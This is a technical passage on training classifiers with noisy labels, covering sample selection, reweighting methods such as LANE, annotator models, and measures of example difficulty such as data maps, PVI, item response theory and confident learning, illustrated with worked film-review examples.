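A network that selects its own training examples by their loss can reinforce its mistakes, because a wrong label it has already learned produces a small loss. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks with different starting weights. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the smallest losses and passes them to the other to train on. This helps if the two networks make different mistakes. It helps much less when the label errors follow a pattern, such as those made by labelling text with a word list, because both networks learn the pattern. Selecting examples by loss also discards rare or difficult examples that are correctly labelled, which may be the only ones of their kind.

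Discarding an example wastes its text, which is usually fine even if the label is wrong. DivideMix (2020) keeps the text and treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled. Two networks supply new labels for them, and training continues on both the relabelled examples and the rest. SelfMix, which Dan Qiao and colleagues designed for text in 2022, needs only one network. It separates the examples with a Gaussian mixture and relabels the suspicious ones with the model's own predictions. To keep the model from confirming its own errors, SelfMix runs it several times with random parts switched off (dropout). SelfMix also trains on blends of examples. If it mixes the internal representations of a positive and a negative review in a ratio of 80 to 20, the target is 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative.

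A gentler version, called "label refurbishment" in the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), replaces each label with a weighted average of the recorded label and the model's prediction. It assumes that the predictions are better than the labels. In the lopsided film-review experiment, two variants of this idea gave the simple network accuracies of 57.8% and 59.0%, against 58.1% for ordinary training. The noise had moved the model's dividing line, so its predictions repeated the annotators' errors.

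### What cleaning gains on real text

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, tested several of these methods on naturally occurring label errors. The task was to recognise sentences too complex for Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. They labelled every sentence from a Wikipedia article "complex" and every sentence from the matching Vikidia article "simple", so the many simple sentences in Wikipedia were mislabelled. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random complex sentence above a random simple one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

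| Training data | No cleaning | Gaussian mixture filter or best single method | Two methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset (English) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Larger dataset (French) | 0.8948 | 0.8984 | 0.9061 |

Here the Gaussian mixture groups sentences by their numerical representations rather than by their losses, so it mainly detects unusual text.

The English gain is large because the plain model scored only 0.52, which means it had learned almost nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, one filter raised the English score to 0.92 by removing only 3,037 of about 363,000 sentences, and a model trained on uncleaned French data scored 0.85 on the English test sentences. Removing less than 1% of the examples is unlikely to fix a model that failed because of wrong labels, so the plain English run probably failed for another reason. One possibility is that the data had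 15 complex sentences for every simple one, which can lead a classifier to answer "complex" every time. The French results are a better guide to what cleaning adds to a properly trained model, and they show a gain of about 0.004 for one method and 0.011 for two.

Cleaning can also do harm. In the earlier version, co-teaching flagged a third of the French sentences as noisy, and the score fell from 0.92 to 0.54. Khallaf and Sharoff checked 230 English sentences that three methods had all flagged and found nothing wrong with 92. Only 46 had a wrong label. Most of the other faults were problems in the text, such as broken sentences and leftover markup.

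Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) also found little benefit in a broader comparison, *AQuA*. They ran 2,400 experiments on images, text, tables and time series, using four programs to find suspicious examples, which they removed before training. With three of the programs, the classifiers did not differ significantly from those trained on uncleaned data, and the fourth generally made them worse. Individual results varied a great deal. On the film reviews without added noise, F1 rose from 84.9 to 90.3 with one program and fell to 69.6 with another.

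### LANE

A program can adjust how much an example counts instead of either keeping or discarding it. *LANE* (Label-Aware Noise Elimination; Sosea and Caragea, 2026) makes this adjustment by following the model's predictions throughout training, and it doesn't remove any examples.

The method starts from the margin, which is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest logit of any other label. A negative margin means the model gives another label a higher logit. In one example from the paper, the text is "The doctors do not have any options for him", and the recorded emotion is fear. The logit is 1.2 for fear and 1.8 for anger, so the margin is −0.6. A second text expresses gratitude for an online support group, but its recorded label is also fear. Its logit is 1.2 for fear and 1.8 for trust, so the margin is again −0.6, although the first label is arguable and the second is plainly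 wrong.

LANE separates them with a second network, trained alongside the classifier, that estimates how similar two labels are for a given text. LANE divides each negative margin by that similarity and leaves positive margins unchanged. The margin for the first text changes only slightly, to −0.67, because fear and anger are similar, while the margin for the second becomes −1.15. LANE then averages each example's adjusted margins over all epochs so far, so one odd prediction has little effect.

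Examples with a positive average count fully. Among those with a negative average, the program computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Examples above μ also count fully, on the assumption that they are difficult but correctly labelled. For the rest, the program multiplies the cross-entropy loss by

weight = exp(−(average margin − μ)² / 2σ²)

An example's weight is 0.61 at one standard deviation below μ, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. A further loss term, the contrastive loss, pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels, especially when the labels are easy to confuse.

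Sosea and Caragea tested LANE with BERT on ten datasets, mostly of emotions, topics and review ratings. With the original labels, plain BERT scored 62.4 on average and LANE scored 64.9. After they shuffled 20% of the training labels, the averages were 42.2 and 46.3. LANE needs about 1.8 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning. They also found that co-teaching and DivideMix scored below plain BERT on three review and question datasets. On Yahoo questions, for example, the two methods scored 68.7 and 69.2, while plain BERT scored 75.4.

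LANE's weighting accounts for only part of its gain. On the four datasets where the paper tests this, LANE beat plain BERT by an average of 4.2 points with 20% noise. Without the weights, but with its second network, contrastive loss and paraphrased training texts, it still led by 2.2 points. Weights based on ordinary margins, which ignore label similarity, were no better on average than no weights.

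Shuffling 20% of the labels lowered plain BERT's score by 20 points on average, and from 58.5 to 11.6 on one dataset of 32 emotions. This is odd, because random errors at much higher rates did far less damage in the BERT experiments described earlier. LANE recovered about a fifth of that loss, but its gain may be smaller where the baseline does not collapse so easily.

LANE is designed to penalize confusions between similar classes least, and these are the mistakes people make most often. Sosea and Caragea report that it still outperformed other methods when they injected such errors. But if annotators regularly label anger as fear, the model will learn to predict fear, so the margins will be positive and the wrong labels will count fully.

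### Help from a language model

The selection methods described so far all check labels using a model trained on those same labels. A large language model can provide an outside check. In LAFT (2023), Song Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers and its confidence in them to sort training examples into easy, hard and mislabelled groups, and trained a smaller model differently on each group. NoiseAL (2024), by Bo Yuan and colleagues, first uses two small models to find doubtful examples, so that the large language model relabels only some of the data.

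*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) uses a similar method. GPT-4o labels the texts, and those where its label matches the recorded one serve as clean examples for training a detector of wrong labels. The detector then splits the whole dataset into clean and noisy examples. GPT-4o relabels the noisy ones, with some clean ones in its prompt as demonstrations, and the final classifier trains on both groups. According to the paper, GPT-4o did not find the right label for every noisy example.

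When a language model and the annotators make independent mistakes, their agreement on a label is strong evidence that it is correct. Suppose a two-class dataset has 20% wrong labels and the model is right 90% of the time. The model's labels match the recorded ones on 74% of the items (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and only 2.7% of those matching labels are wrong. If the model and the annotators tend to misread the same texts, many more of the matching labels will be wrong, and the procedure won't detect these errors. There is also less reason to train on the recorded labels as language models improve. If the model's own labels are already more accurate than the annotators', a developer can train on those instead, as Khan and Misri did.

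### Keeping every annotator's label

When several people have labelled each item, a developer can keep their votes instead of reducing them to one label. The simplest way is to train on the distribution. If seven of ten annotators call a review positive, the loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of "positive". It is lowest when p is 0.7, so the model learns that such reviews divide people. This is the setting in which Ahfock and McLachlan found votes more useful than true labels, and it depends on the votes reflecting real uncertainty. If three of the ten misread the sentence about the jurors, the model learns their misreading as a 30% chance of being right.

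Other methods model each annotator. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) gave each annotator a separate transition matrix, used as in forward correction. The classifier predicts the true class, each matrix turns that into a prediction of the annotator's label, and cross-entropy compares this prediction with the label the annotator actually gave. The method learns the matrices and the classifier together and, unlike the Dawid-Skene procedure, uses the items' content as well as the annotators' labels.

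When a program learns a classifier and an annotator's confusion matrix together, different combinations of the two can fit the labels equally well. Suppose an annotator labels 80% of each of two classes correctly. The program could learn a perfect classifier and a matrix with 0.8 on the diagonal, or a classifier that copies the annotator's mistakes and a matrix with 1.0 on the diagonal, meaning the annotator is always right. Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty equal to the sum of the diagonal, which is 1.6 in the first case and 2.0 in the second. The penalty favours the solution with the least reliable annotators. Tanno and colleagues prove that this solution is correct if the model fits the labels exactly and annotators, on average, choose the right class more often than any particular wrong one. The method can work with a single label per item, but it assumes that annotators err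 independently and that their mistakes don't depend on the item.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, drop the last assumption. In their simplest model, the probability that annotator j labels item i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where θ is the annotator's ability and β the item's difficulty. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on an item of difficulty 2. In GLAD, difficulty only pushes competent people towards guessing, but this formula can also represent items that most people get wrong.

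The program first estimates annotators' abilities, item difficulties and labels from the votes alone, starting with the majority vote. Wullschleger and colleagues then use these estimates in two ways. In joint training, they adjust the classifier's prediction for each annotator and item. If the classifier gives a review a probability of 0.7 of being positive and the annotator has a 73% chance of labelling it correctly, the predicted chance of a "positive" vote is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.59. Training updates the classifier and the estimates of annotators' abilities together. In the curriculum version, the program estimates the classifier's ability after each epoch and trains it only on items whose difficulty does not exceed that ability.

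Wullschleger and colleagues compared these with other methods on six datasets of text, images and music, using majority-vote labels as the baseline. They measured F1 and calibration. If a model is well calibrated, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A method called AnnotMix had the best F1 but poor calibration. No method was significantly better than the majority vote on both measures. The simplest curriculum version improved both, but the improvement in calibration was not significant. They did not tune each method's settings, and they say that tuning can change such rankings substantially.

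### The objection from clean validation data

Most of these methods have settings to choose, most importantly when to stop training. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Weaker Than You Think* that researchers had been choosing these settings using correctly labelled validation sets. A developer who has such a set could train on it instead.

They tested the objection on eight English text datasets whose training labels came mostly from simple rules, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The argument has three steps:

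1. Without clean validation labels, the methods failed. When the validation labels came from the same rules as the training labels, the trained models were barely more accurate than the rules, and no better than models with randomly chosen settings.
2. Clean labels were more useful for training than for validation. With ten clean examples per class, fine-tuning on those alone beat COSINE, one of the best elaborate methods, on most of the sentence-level tasks. COSINE had used the same examples for validation, along with thousands of noisy ones for training. Marking names took more, up to 400 clean sentences on one dataset.
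3. A simple method made good use of both kinds of label. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the noisy labels and then on the clean ones. Even with five clean examples per class, this was about as good as adding the same final step to the elaborate methods. With 50 per class, the noisy data added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

The objection applies to LANE, since Sosea and Caragea added errors only to the training labels. They did not compare LANE with a model that also trained on the validation set.

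One reply to this argument is that COSINE was still ahead when fewer than five clean examples per class were available. Zhu and colleagues also concede that a developer who knows the noise rate might choose settings without clean labels, and that a few clean examples may not be enough in languages without a strong pretrained model. The first step of the argument may also depend on the kind of noise. Labelling rules make the same mistakes in the training and validation sets, so a model that copies those mistakes gets a higher validation score. With random errors, a noisy validation set can be good enough, as it was for deciding when to stop training BERT. Patrini and colleagues used only noisy labels for validation in most of their experiments, and Wullschleger and colleagues held back part of the crowd-labelled data for validation.

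None of these replies undermines the third step. A new method has to beat plain fine-tuning on all the available labels, first the noisy ones and then the clean ones. Few papers make that comparison.

### More labels or better ones

The earlier formula for random errors in a two-class task implies that a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels when 20% of them are wrong. Careful labels are then the better purchase only if each costs less than 2.8 times as much. Khan and Misri's estimates for the same error rate imply a similar ratio of 2.6 for random errors, but 6.2 for errors that models were prone to make.

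The formula also suggests that when unlabelled texts are plentiful, it is better to label more texts once each than to collect several votes per text. If annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. That majority label is worth about 1.7 single votes on different texts but costs as much as three. Repeated votes make more sense when texts are scarce, or when the aim is to find out which items are disputed.

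When annotators or rules share a mistake, extra labels from the same source repeat it, and a small number of labels from a better source can be more useful than many from the original one. A small clean set can also be combined with a large noisy one, as in Patrini and colleagues' experiment with clothing photographs. A network trained on 50,000 expert-checked labels reached an accuracy of 75.2%. One trained on a million noisy labels with forward correction reached 69.8%, and further training on the 50,000 clean labels raised that to 80.4%. Patrini and colleagues did not try the same sequence without the correction, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the correction.

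The choice of items to relabel also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that the final round of training worked best when about half of the clean labels differed from the noisy ones, and much less well when more than 70% matched. If 20% of the labels are wrong, experts who relabel a random sample will leave about 80% of the labels unchanged. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain more by sending the experts items whose labels look doubtful.

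## Measures of how hard an example is

To decide which labels experts should check first, a developer needs a score for every example. Researchers use many such scores and call most of them "difficulty", although some describe people, some describe one model and some describe a large group of models. Three film reviews, all with the gold label "negative", illustrate the differences:

- "Dull, ugly and an hour too long." The label is correct and obvious.
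- The review from earlier that praises the cast, the score and every shot, then mentions walking out after twenty minutes. The label is correct, but a small classifier may struggle with it.
- "Warm, funny and beautifully acted." The label is wrong.

### Annotator entropy

Annotator entropy measures how evenly people's votes are spread over the possible labels:

entropy = −the sum, over labels, of p log₂ p

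where p is the share of annotators who chose the label. It is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1.58 bits if the votes are split evenly among three labels. The NLI item about the boats, with 48, 45 and 7 votes, has an entropy of 1.30 bits. Careful readers would agree on all three film reviews, so each has an entropy of 0. The formula doesn't contain the gold label, so the error in the third review has no effect on it.

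In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, the best NLI models of 2020 were almost always right on items where the human votes had low entropy and barely better than chance where they had high entropy. Some of that gap is unavoidable. If the votes are split 51 to 49, the gold label depends on a couple of people, and even an excellent reader will often disagree with it. The study selected SNLI and MNLI items on which the original majority label had won only three of five votes. When 100 new votes replaced those five, the majority label changed on 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full sets.

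### Loss and perplexity

The simplest measure of how hard an example is for a model is the model's loss on the gold label. For longer texts, researchers often use perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The perplexity of a review measures how unusual its wording is for a language model, whatever the label, while the loss on a reference answer measures how badly the model predicts that answer.

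In *ZPD Detector*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rated the difficulty of training questions by the model's loss on the reference answers. Some questions had a low loss even though the model answered them incorrectly, so they raised the score of every wrongly answered question to at least the dataset's average. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the loss is averaged over tokens. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, and the model predicts 49 of them with a loss of 0.05 each but gives the decisive number a probability of 0.01. The average loss is only 0.14.

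### Forgetting events and the area under the margin

An example's loss at a single moment can be due to chance, so other measures follow each example through training. One counts forgetting events, in which a model misclassifies an example that it got right the time before. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted these events for image networks. About 92% of the images in a simple dataset of handwritten digits were never forgotten in any of five training runs, but only 31% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 were never forgotten. The counts for CIFAR-10 were similar from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.89, so they mostly reflect the examples rather than chance. The raw count misses examples the model never learned, because it can't forget them, so the paper ranks these examples as if the model had forgotten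 them infinitely often.

The area under the margin (AUM) also takes account of how clearly the model is right or wrong. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define it as the average margin over T epochs:

AUM = (1/T) × the sum, over epochs, of (logit of the gold label − highest other logit)

LANE starts from the same margins. A negative AUM means that the model mostly gave another label a higher score, but zero does not reliably separate correct labels from wrong ones. In tests with 40% random errors, most of the CIFAR-10 pictures with a negative AUM were mislabelled. On CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled pictures also had a negative AUM.

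### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, plot every training example on a chart called a data map. The vertical axis is confidence, the mean probability that the model gives to the gold label over E epochs:

confidence = (1/E) × the sum, over epochs, of p(gold label)

The horizontal axis is variability, the standard deviation of the same probabilities:

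variability = √[(1/E) × the sum, over epochs, of (p(gold label) − confidence)²]

Another measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the model chose the gold label. Below are invented probabilities for the three reviews and the measures calculated from them. With two classes, the margin in each epoch is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| | "Dull, ugly…" | Walked out | "Warm, funny…" (wrong label) |
|---|---|---|---|
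| p("negative") in epochs 1 to 5 | 0.80, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.30, 0.65, 0.40, 0.85, 0.70 | 0.20, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.08 |
| Confidence | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Variability | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Correctness | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 1 | 0 (never learned) |
| AUM | 3.5 | 0.4 | −2.7 |
| Loss after epoch 5 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 2.53 |

The first review falls in the top left corner of the map, which Swayamdipta and colleagues call "easy to learn". Most examples in their four datasets are there. The second is further to the right, in the "ambiguous" region. The third is in the bottom left corner, "hard to learn", because the model consistently gives its label a low probability.

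"Ambiguous" here means that the model's prediction keeps changing during training, not that the text has two defensible readings. The review by the person who walked out, for example, is clear to human readers. When Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map of SNLI with annotators' votes, they found that people agreed more on examples where the model's confidence was high. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about human agreement.

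Confidence and variability were fairly stable when the same model was retrained from different starting weights, with correlations of at least 0.75. A different model produces a similar map overall, but a given example may fall in another region.

### Pointwise V-information

Encrypting a review doesn't remove any information about its sentiment, since anyone with the key can recover the text, but a classifier can no longer use that information. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore measure how much a text helps a particular family of models, V, to predict the label. For BERT, they fine-tune one copy on the texts and labels, and another on the same labels with every text left blank. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example is

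PVI = log₂ p(gold label, given the text) − log₂ p(gold label, given a blank)

They calculate it on examples that neither copy was trained on. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, so the blank-text copy gives each label a probability of 0.5, and that the other copy gives "Warm, funny and beautifully acted" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. Then

PVI with the correct label, "positive" = log₂ 0.95 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.07 + 1 = 0.93 bits

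PVI with the wrong label, "negative" = log₂ 0.05 − log₂ 0.5 = −4.32 + 1 = −3.32 bits

A negative value means that the model would have predicted the recorded label better without reading the text. One of the lowest values in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, was −3.5 bits for "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset labels as ungrammatical. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this label may well be wrong.

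When the classes are equally common, PVI ranks examples exactly as their loss on unseen data does. The blank-text copy matters when some classes are more common than others. If 90% of reviews were positive, it would already give "positive" a probability of 0.9, so the rave's correct label would have a PVI of only 0.08 bits.

The average PVI over a dataset, called V-information, measures how easy the whole dataset is for that family of models. It can also help explain why a dataset is easy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words in SNLI and retrained BERT, the average for contradictions fell only from 1.31 to 1.22 bits, so word order contributed little.

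### Item response theory

The measures so far depend on a single training run or a few. Item response theory instead uses the answers that many people or models give to the same items. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A respondent whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success, and a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. If b is 1 and a is 2, respondents with abilities of 0.5 and 1.5 succeed 27% and 73% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 44% and 56%, so the item hardly separates them. With a fixed at 1, this becomes the simpler formula that Wullschleger and colleagues used for annotators. Longer versions add a parameter for lucky guesses and another for items that even very able respondents miss, which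 can point to an error in the answer key.

The curve gives difficulty for humans or for models, depending on whose answers it is fitted to. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) fitted it to 1.7 million student responses to 2,548 school problems. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to the benchmark results of 102 language models and used it to choose the questions that will measure a given model's ability most precisely. Among questions with equal discrimination, these are the ones the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. As a model improves during pretraining, the chosen questions change from very easy to very hard. The method can't rank questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly, because they all receive the same maximum difficulty.

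Discrimination may depend on wording as well as content. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimates discrimination for the same maths problems in several languages and reports an average correlation between languages of only 0.10, although imprecise estimates could also produce a figure that low. The formula assumes that respondents differ in overall ability but find the same items hard. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each model and each item a position in a two-dimensional space. A model is then more likely to correctly answer the items closest to it.

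### Pass rate

Reasoning models write out a solution before they answer, and the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers therefore often measure difficulty by the pass rate:

pass rate = correct answers / attempts

The equivalent of pass rate for people is item facility, which *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) defines as the share of test takers who answer correctly. Item facility is usually based on one attempt by each of many people, rather than repeated attempts by one model.

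For the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), developers had two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, attempt each maths problem 16 times and each programming problem eight times. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved, since these give reinforcement learning no mix of successes and failures to compare.

| | Never solved | Always solved | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
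| Maths, 7 billion weights | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| Maths, 32 billion weights | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Programming, 7 billion weights | 28.0% | 24.0% | 48.0% |
| Programming, 32 billion weights | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |

The larger model left far fewer programming problems unsolved than the smaller one, but almost as many maths problems. Some of those maths problems may therefore have wrong answers in the key or be impossible to answer as written. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a physics model, likewise treats a pass rate of zero as a sign that a question is either very hard or malformed. A pass rate above zero doesn't guarantee a sound problem either. The Skywork developers found that their filter had passed the question "Which number is greater than 0.7", which came with no numbers to choose from. They suspect that the models had trained on similar problems or that the answer was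 easy to guess.

A pass rate is also only an estimate. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that 16 attempts will all fail. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025), two problems had a pass rate of 100% at the last sampling step. When the model attempted each of them 32 times, it solved one every time and the other only 69% of the time.

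### Do the measures agree?

Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, divide measures by whether they come from people or models, and by whether they depend on the task:

| | General | Specific to the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Length, rare words, sentence structure, readability | Annotator entropy |
| **Model** | Perplexity of the text before fine-tuning | Confidence, variability, correctness, loss |

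One study compared measures of difficulty on 3,647 SNLI items, using BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with ten training runs each. The general human measures mostly had low or moderate correlations with one another (below 0.5). The main exceptions were sentence length with grammatical complexity (0.71) and readability with the age at which people learn the words (−0.58). Perplexity was not correlated with any of these measures.

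The general measures were also very poor predictors of the task-specific ones. Together, they explained less than 5% of the variance in annotator entropy and less than 10% of the variance in any measure from fine-tuning. Long sentences and rare words evidently don't make an NLI item much harder for annotators or for these models. Annotator entropy, however, was related to the models' confidence, correctness and average loss.

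Each item in the study had only four votes, which can split in four ways (4–0, 3–1, 2–2 and 2–1–1). Entropy was therefore a crude measure of disagreement, and nothing could have predicted it very well. SNLI sentences are also short descriptions of everyday scenes, and length or rare vocabulary could matter more in contracts or medical notes.

*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports similar results for translation. It defines a text's difficulty by the quality of a given translator's translation into a given language. This difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.12 with text length, −0.04 with word rarity, and only 0.08 with GPT-4o's ratings of how hard each text would be to translate. Difficulty also varied by translator, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between pairs of AI systems and 0.11 to 0.14 between an AI system and a human. These correlations are low partly because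 the ratings of translation quality are noisy.

Measures from similar models trained on the same labels agree much better. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between different models' PVI on SNLI. On CoLA, where BERT finds less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.74 between an example's number of forgetting events and its average margin when forgotten. This agreement is weak evidence that an item is inherently hard, because the measures all use the same gold label and a wrong label affects them all.

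### Whose difficulty do language models represent?

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 language models to test whether a problem's difficulty could be predicted from a model's internal activity before it writes an answer. The highest rank correlation between the probes' predictions and difficulty scores based on human results was 0.88 for problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and 0.81 for programming contest problems. The highest correlation was 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose difficulty scores were based on language models' results.

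Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that the models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the human and model scores come from different sets of problems. The human scores are for competition problems, which range from simple to very hard, and whose topic and wording may reveal how hard they are. The model scores are for GSM8K problems, which are much more alike, so any ranking of them is harder to predict. A fairer test would use human and model results for the same problems.

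They also followed a model with 1.5 billion weights through reinforcement learning on mathematics. As its test accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty improved and the probe for model difficulty got worse. This may be because the GSM8K scores reflect which problems were hard for a fixed group of other models, and those scores may become less relevant as a model improves.

### Why difficulty changes, and why wrong labels look hard

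The Skywork results show how much an example's difficulty depends on the model. In *Magistral* (2025), the company Mistral describes selecting maths problems with an older model, then training a stronger one and using that to select again. Selecting with the older model alone would probably have discarded many hard but valid problems as unsolvable.

An example's measured difficulty also depends on when in training it is measured. Suppose the mislabelled rave stays in training for 50 epochs, and the model memorises its label after the fifth, giving that label a probability of 0.99 from then on. The example's loss falls from 2.53 to 0.01, and its confidence over all 50 epochs is 0.90, close to that of an easy example. Pleiss and colleagues therefore stop measuring margins before the network has time to memorise difficult and mislabelled examples.

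Finally, most of the measures depend on the label. If it is wrong, correctly labelled examples of similar texts teach the model to predict something else, so the example looks hard even when the text is easy. Swayamdipta and colleagues confirmed this by reversing the labels of 1% of the examples in a dataset of pronoun puzzles, choosing ones that had been easy to learn. After retraining, the model's confidence in the reversed labels was much lower. The usual effects are:

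| Measure | Whose difficulty | Usual effect of an isolated wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator entropy | The annotators' | None |
| Perplexity of the text | One language model's | None |
| Loss | One model's at one moment | Rises until the model memorises the label |
| Forgetting events | One model's during training | Rise, unless the model never learns the label |
| AUM | One model's during training | Falls, often below zero |
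| Confidence on a data map | One model's during training | Falls |
| Variability on a data map | One model's during training | May rise or stay low |
| PVI | A model family's on one dataset | Falls, often below zero |
| Difficulty in item response theory | That of the people or models tested | Rises |
| Pass rate | One model's over repeated attempts | Falls, often to zero |

These effects occur only when the rest of the data supports the correct label. When Chong and colleagues trained a model on crowd workers' labels for tweets, it learned many of the crowd's habitual mistakes. Such a model has a low loss on wrong labels that match those mistakes and a high loss on the correct labels for the same kinds of tweets.

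## Telling a mislabelled example from a hard one

A mislabelled example and a hard one can produce the same loss. The word-counting classifier had the same loss on the mislabelled rave review as on the correctly labelled review by the person who walked out. If a developer reversed both labels, the rave's label would become correct and the other review's label would become wrong.

Hard examples can easily outnumber mislabelled ones. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 reviews are mislabelled and another 1,000 are hard. If a model has a high loss on 180 of the mislabelled reviews and 300 of the hard ones, only 38% of the high-loss reviews have wrong labels. If a better model has a high loss on the same 180 mislabelled reviews but only 50 of the hard ones, the share rises to 78%.

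### What detectors use besides the loss

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, reimplemented 18 detectors and tested them on nine English datasets, because most researchers had tested their detectors only on their own data. The study covers both wrong labels and inconsistent ones. The news dataset CoNLL-2003, for example, wrongly marks the city of Durban as a person. Labels are inconsistent when an item allows more than one and annotators chose differently for similar items. CoNLL-2003 marks "Wimbledon" as a location in the body of one article and as "miscellaneous" in its headline.

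Some detectors give a yes-or-no verdict on each label, while others rank all the labels from most to least suspicious. They also differ in what they know about an example and in what they have to assume:

| Detector | Extra information | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Variation n-grams | Labels of the same words in the same context elsewhere | The rarer label is the mistake |
| Retagging | Prediction of a model trained on other examples | The model is right when it contradicts the label |
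| Data-map confidence | Predictions throughout training | Models learn hard items sooner or later |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | Labels of similar texts | Similar texts have the same label |
| Diverse ensemble | Predictions of models with different designs | Different models make different mistakes |
| Item response theory | Which models get the item right | Abler models are right more often |

Other methods that Goswami and colleagues describe need several annotators' labels for each item, or an expert to consult. One of them, CINCER, shows the expert a training example that conflicts with the suspicious one, making it easier to tell which of the two is wrong.

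Testing a detector requires data with known errors, which is hard to get. Klie and colleagues put random errors into three of their nine datasets, although they note that such errors are often easy to spot. In two others, the known errors are those that an earlier detector flagged and people then confirmed. Any error that the earlier detector missed counts as a correct label, so these two datasets favour detectors that resemble it.

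### Confident learning

One of those earlier detectors was confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, designed to work with any classifier. It starts with held-out probabilities from cross-validation. Suppose that ten film reviews get these:

| Recorded label | Held-out probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Positive | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.25 |
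| Negative | 0.25, 0.35, 0.55, 0.85 |

The next step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label. For "positive" it is 4.80 / 6 = 0.80. The four reviews labelled negative have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.15 of being negative, so the threshold for "negative" is 0.50. Using separate thresholds adjusts for the model's greater confidence about positive reviews than about negative ones.

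The program then counts an example as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. (If it reaches several thresholds, the program picks the class with the highest probability.) The counts form a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

| | Probably positive | Probably negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled positive** | 5 | 1 |
| **Labelled negative** | 1 | 2 |

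The two examples off the diagonal are the suspected errors. The tenth review, labelled "negative" with a 0.55 probability of being positive, is not in the table because it reaches neither threshold, but retagging would have flagged it.

To estimate the noise rate, the program scales each row so that its counts add up to the number of labels it should contain. The second row adds up to three instead of four, so its counts become 1.33 and 2.67. The suspected errors then add up to 2.33 out of ten labels, a noise rate of about 23%. The same table also gives an estimate of the transition matrix.

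Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if the noise is class-dependent and the model's errors are too small to push any probability across a threshold. Those conditions are least likely to hold for hard items. The thresholds protect items on which the model is unsure, such as the tenth review, but not items on which it is confidently mistaken. If the model gave the walked-out review a 0.85 probability of being positive, the method would flag its correct label as an error.

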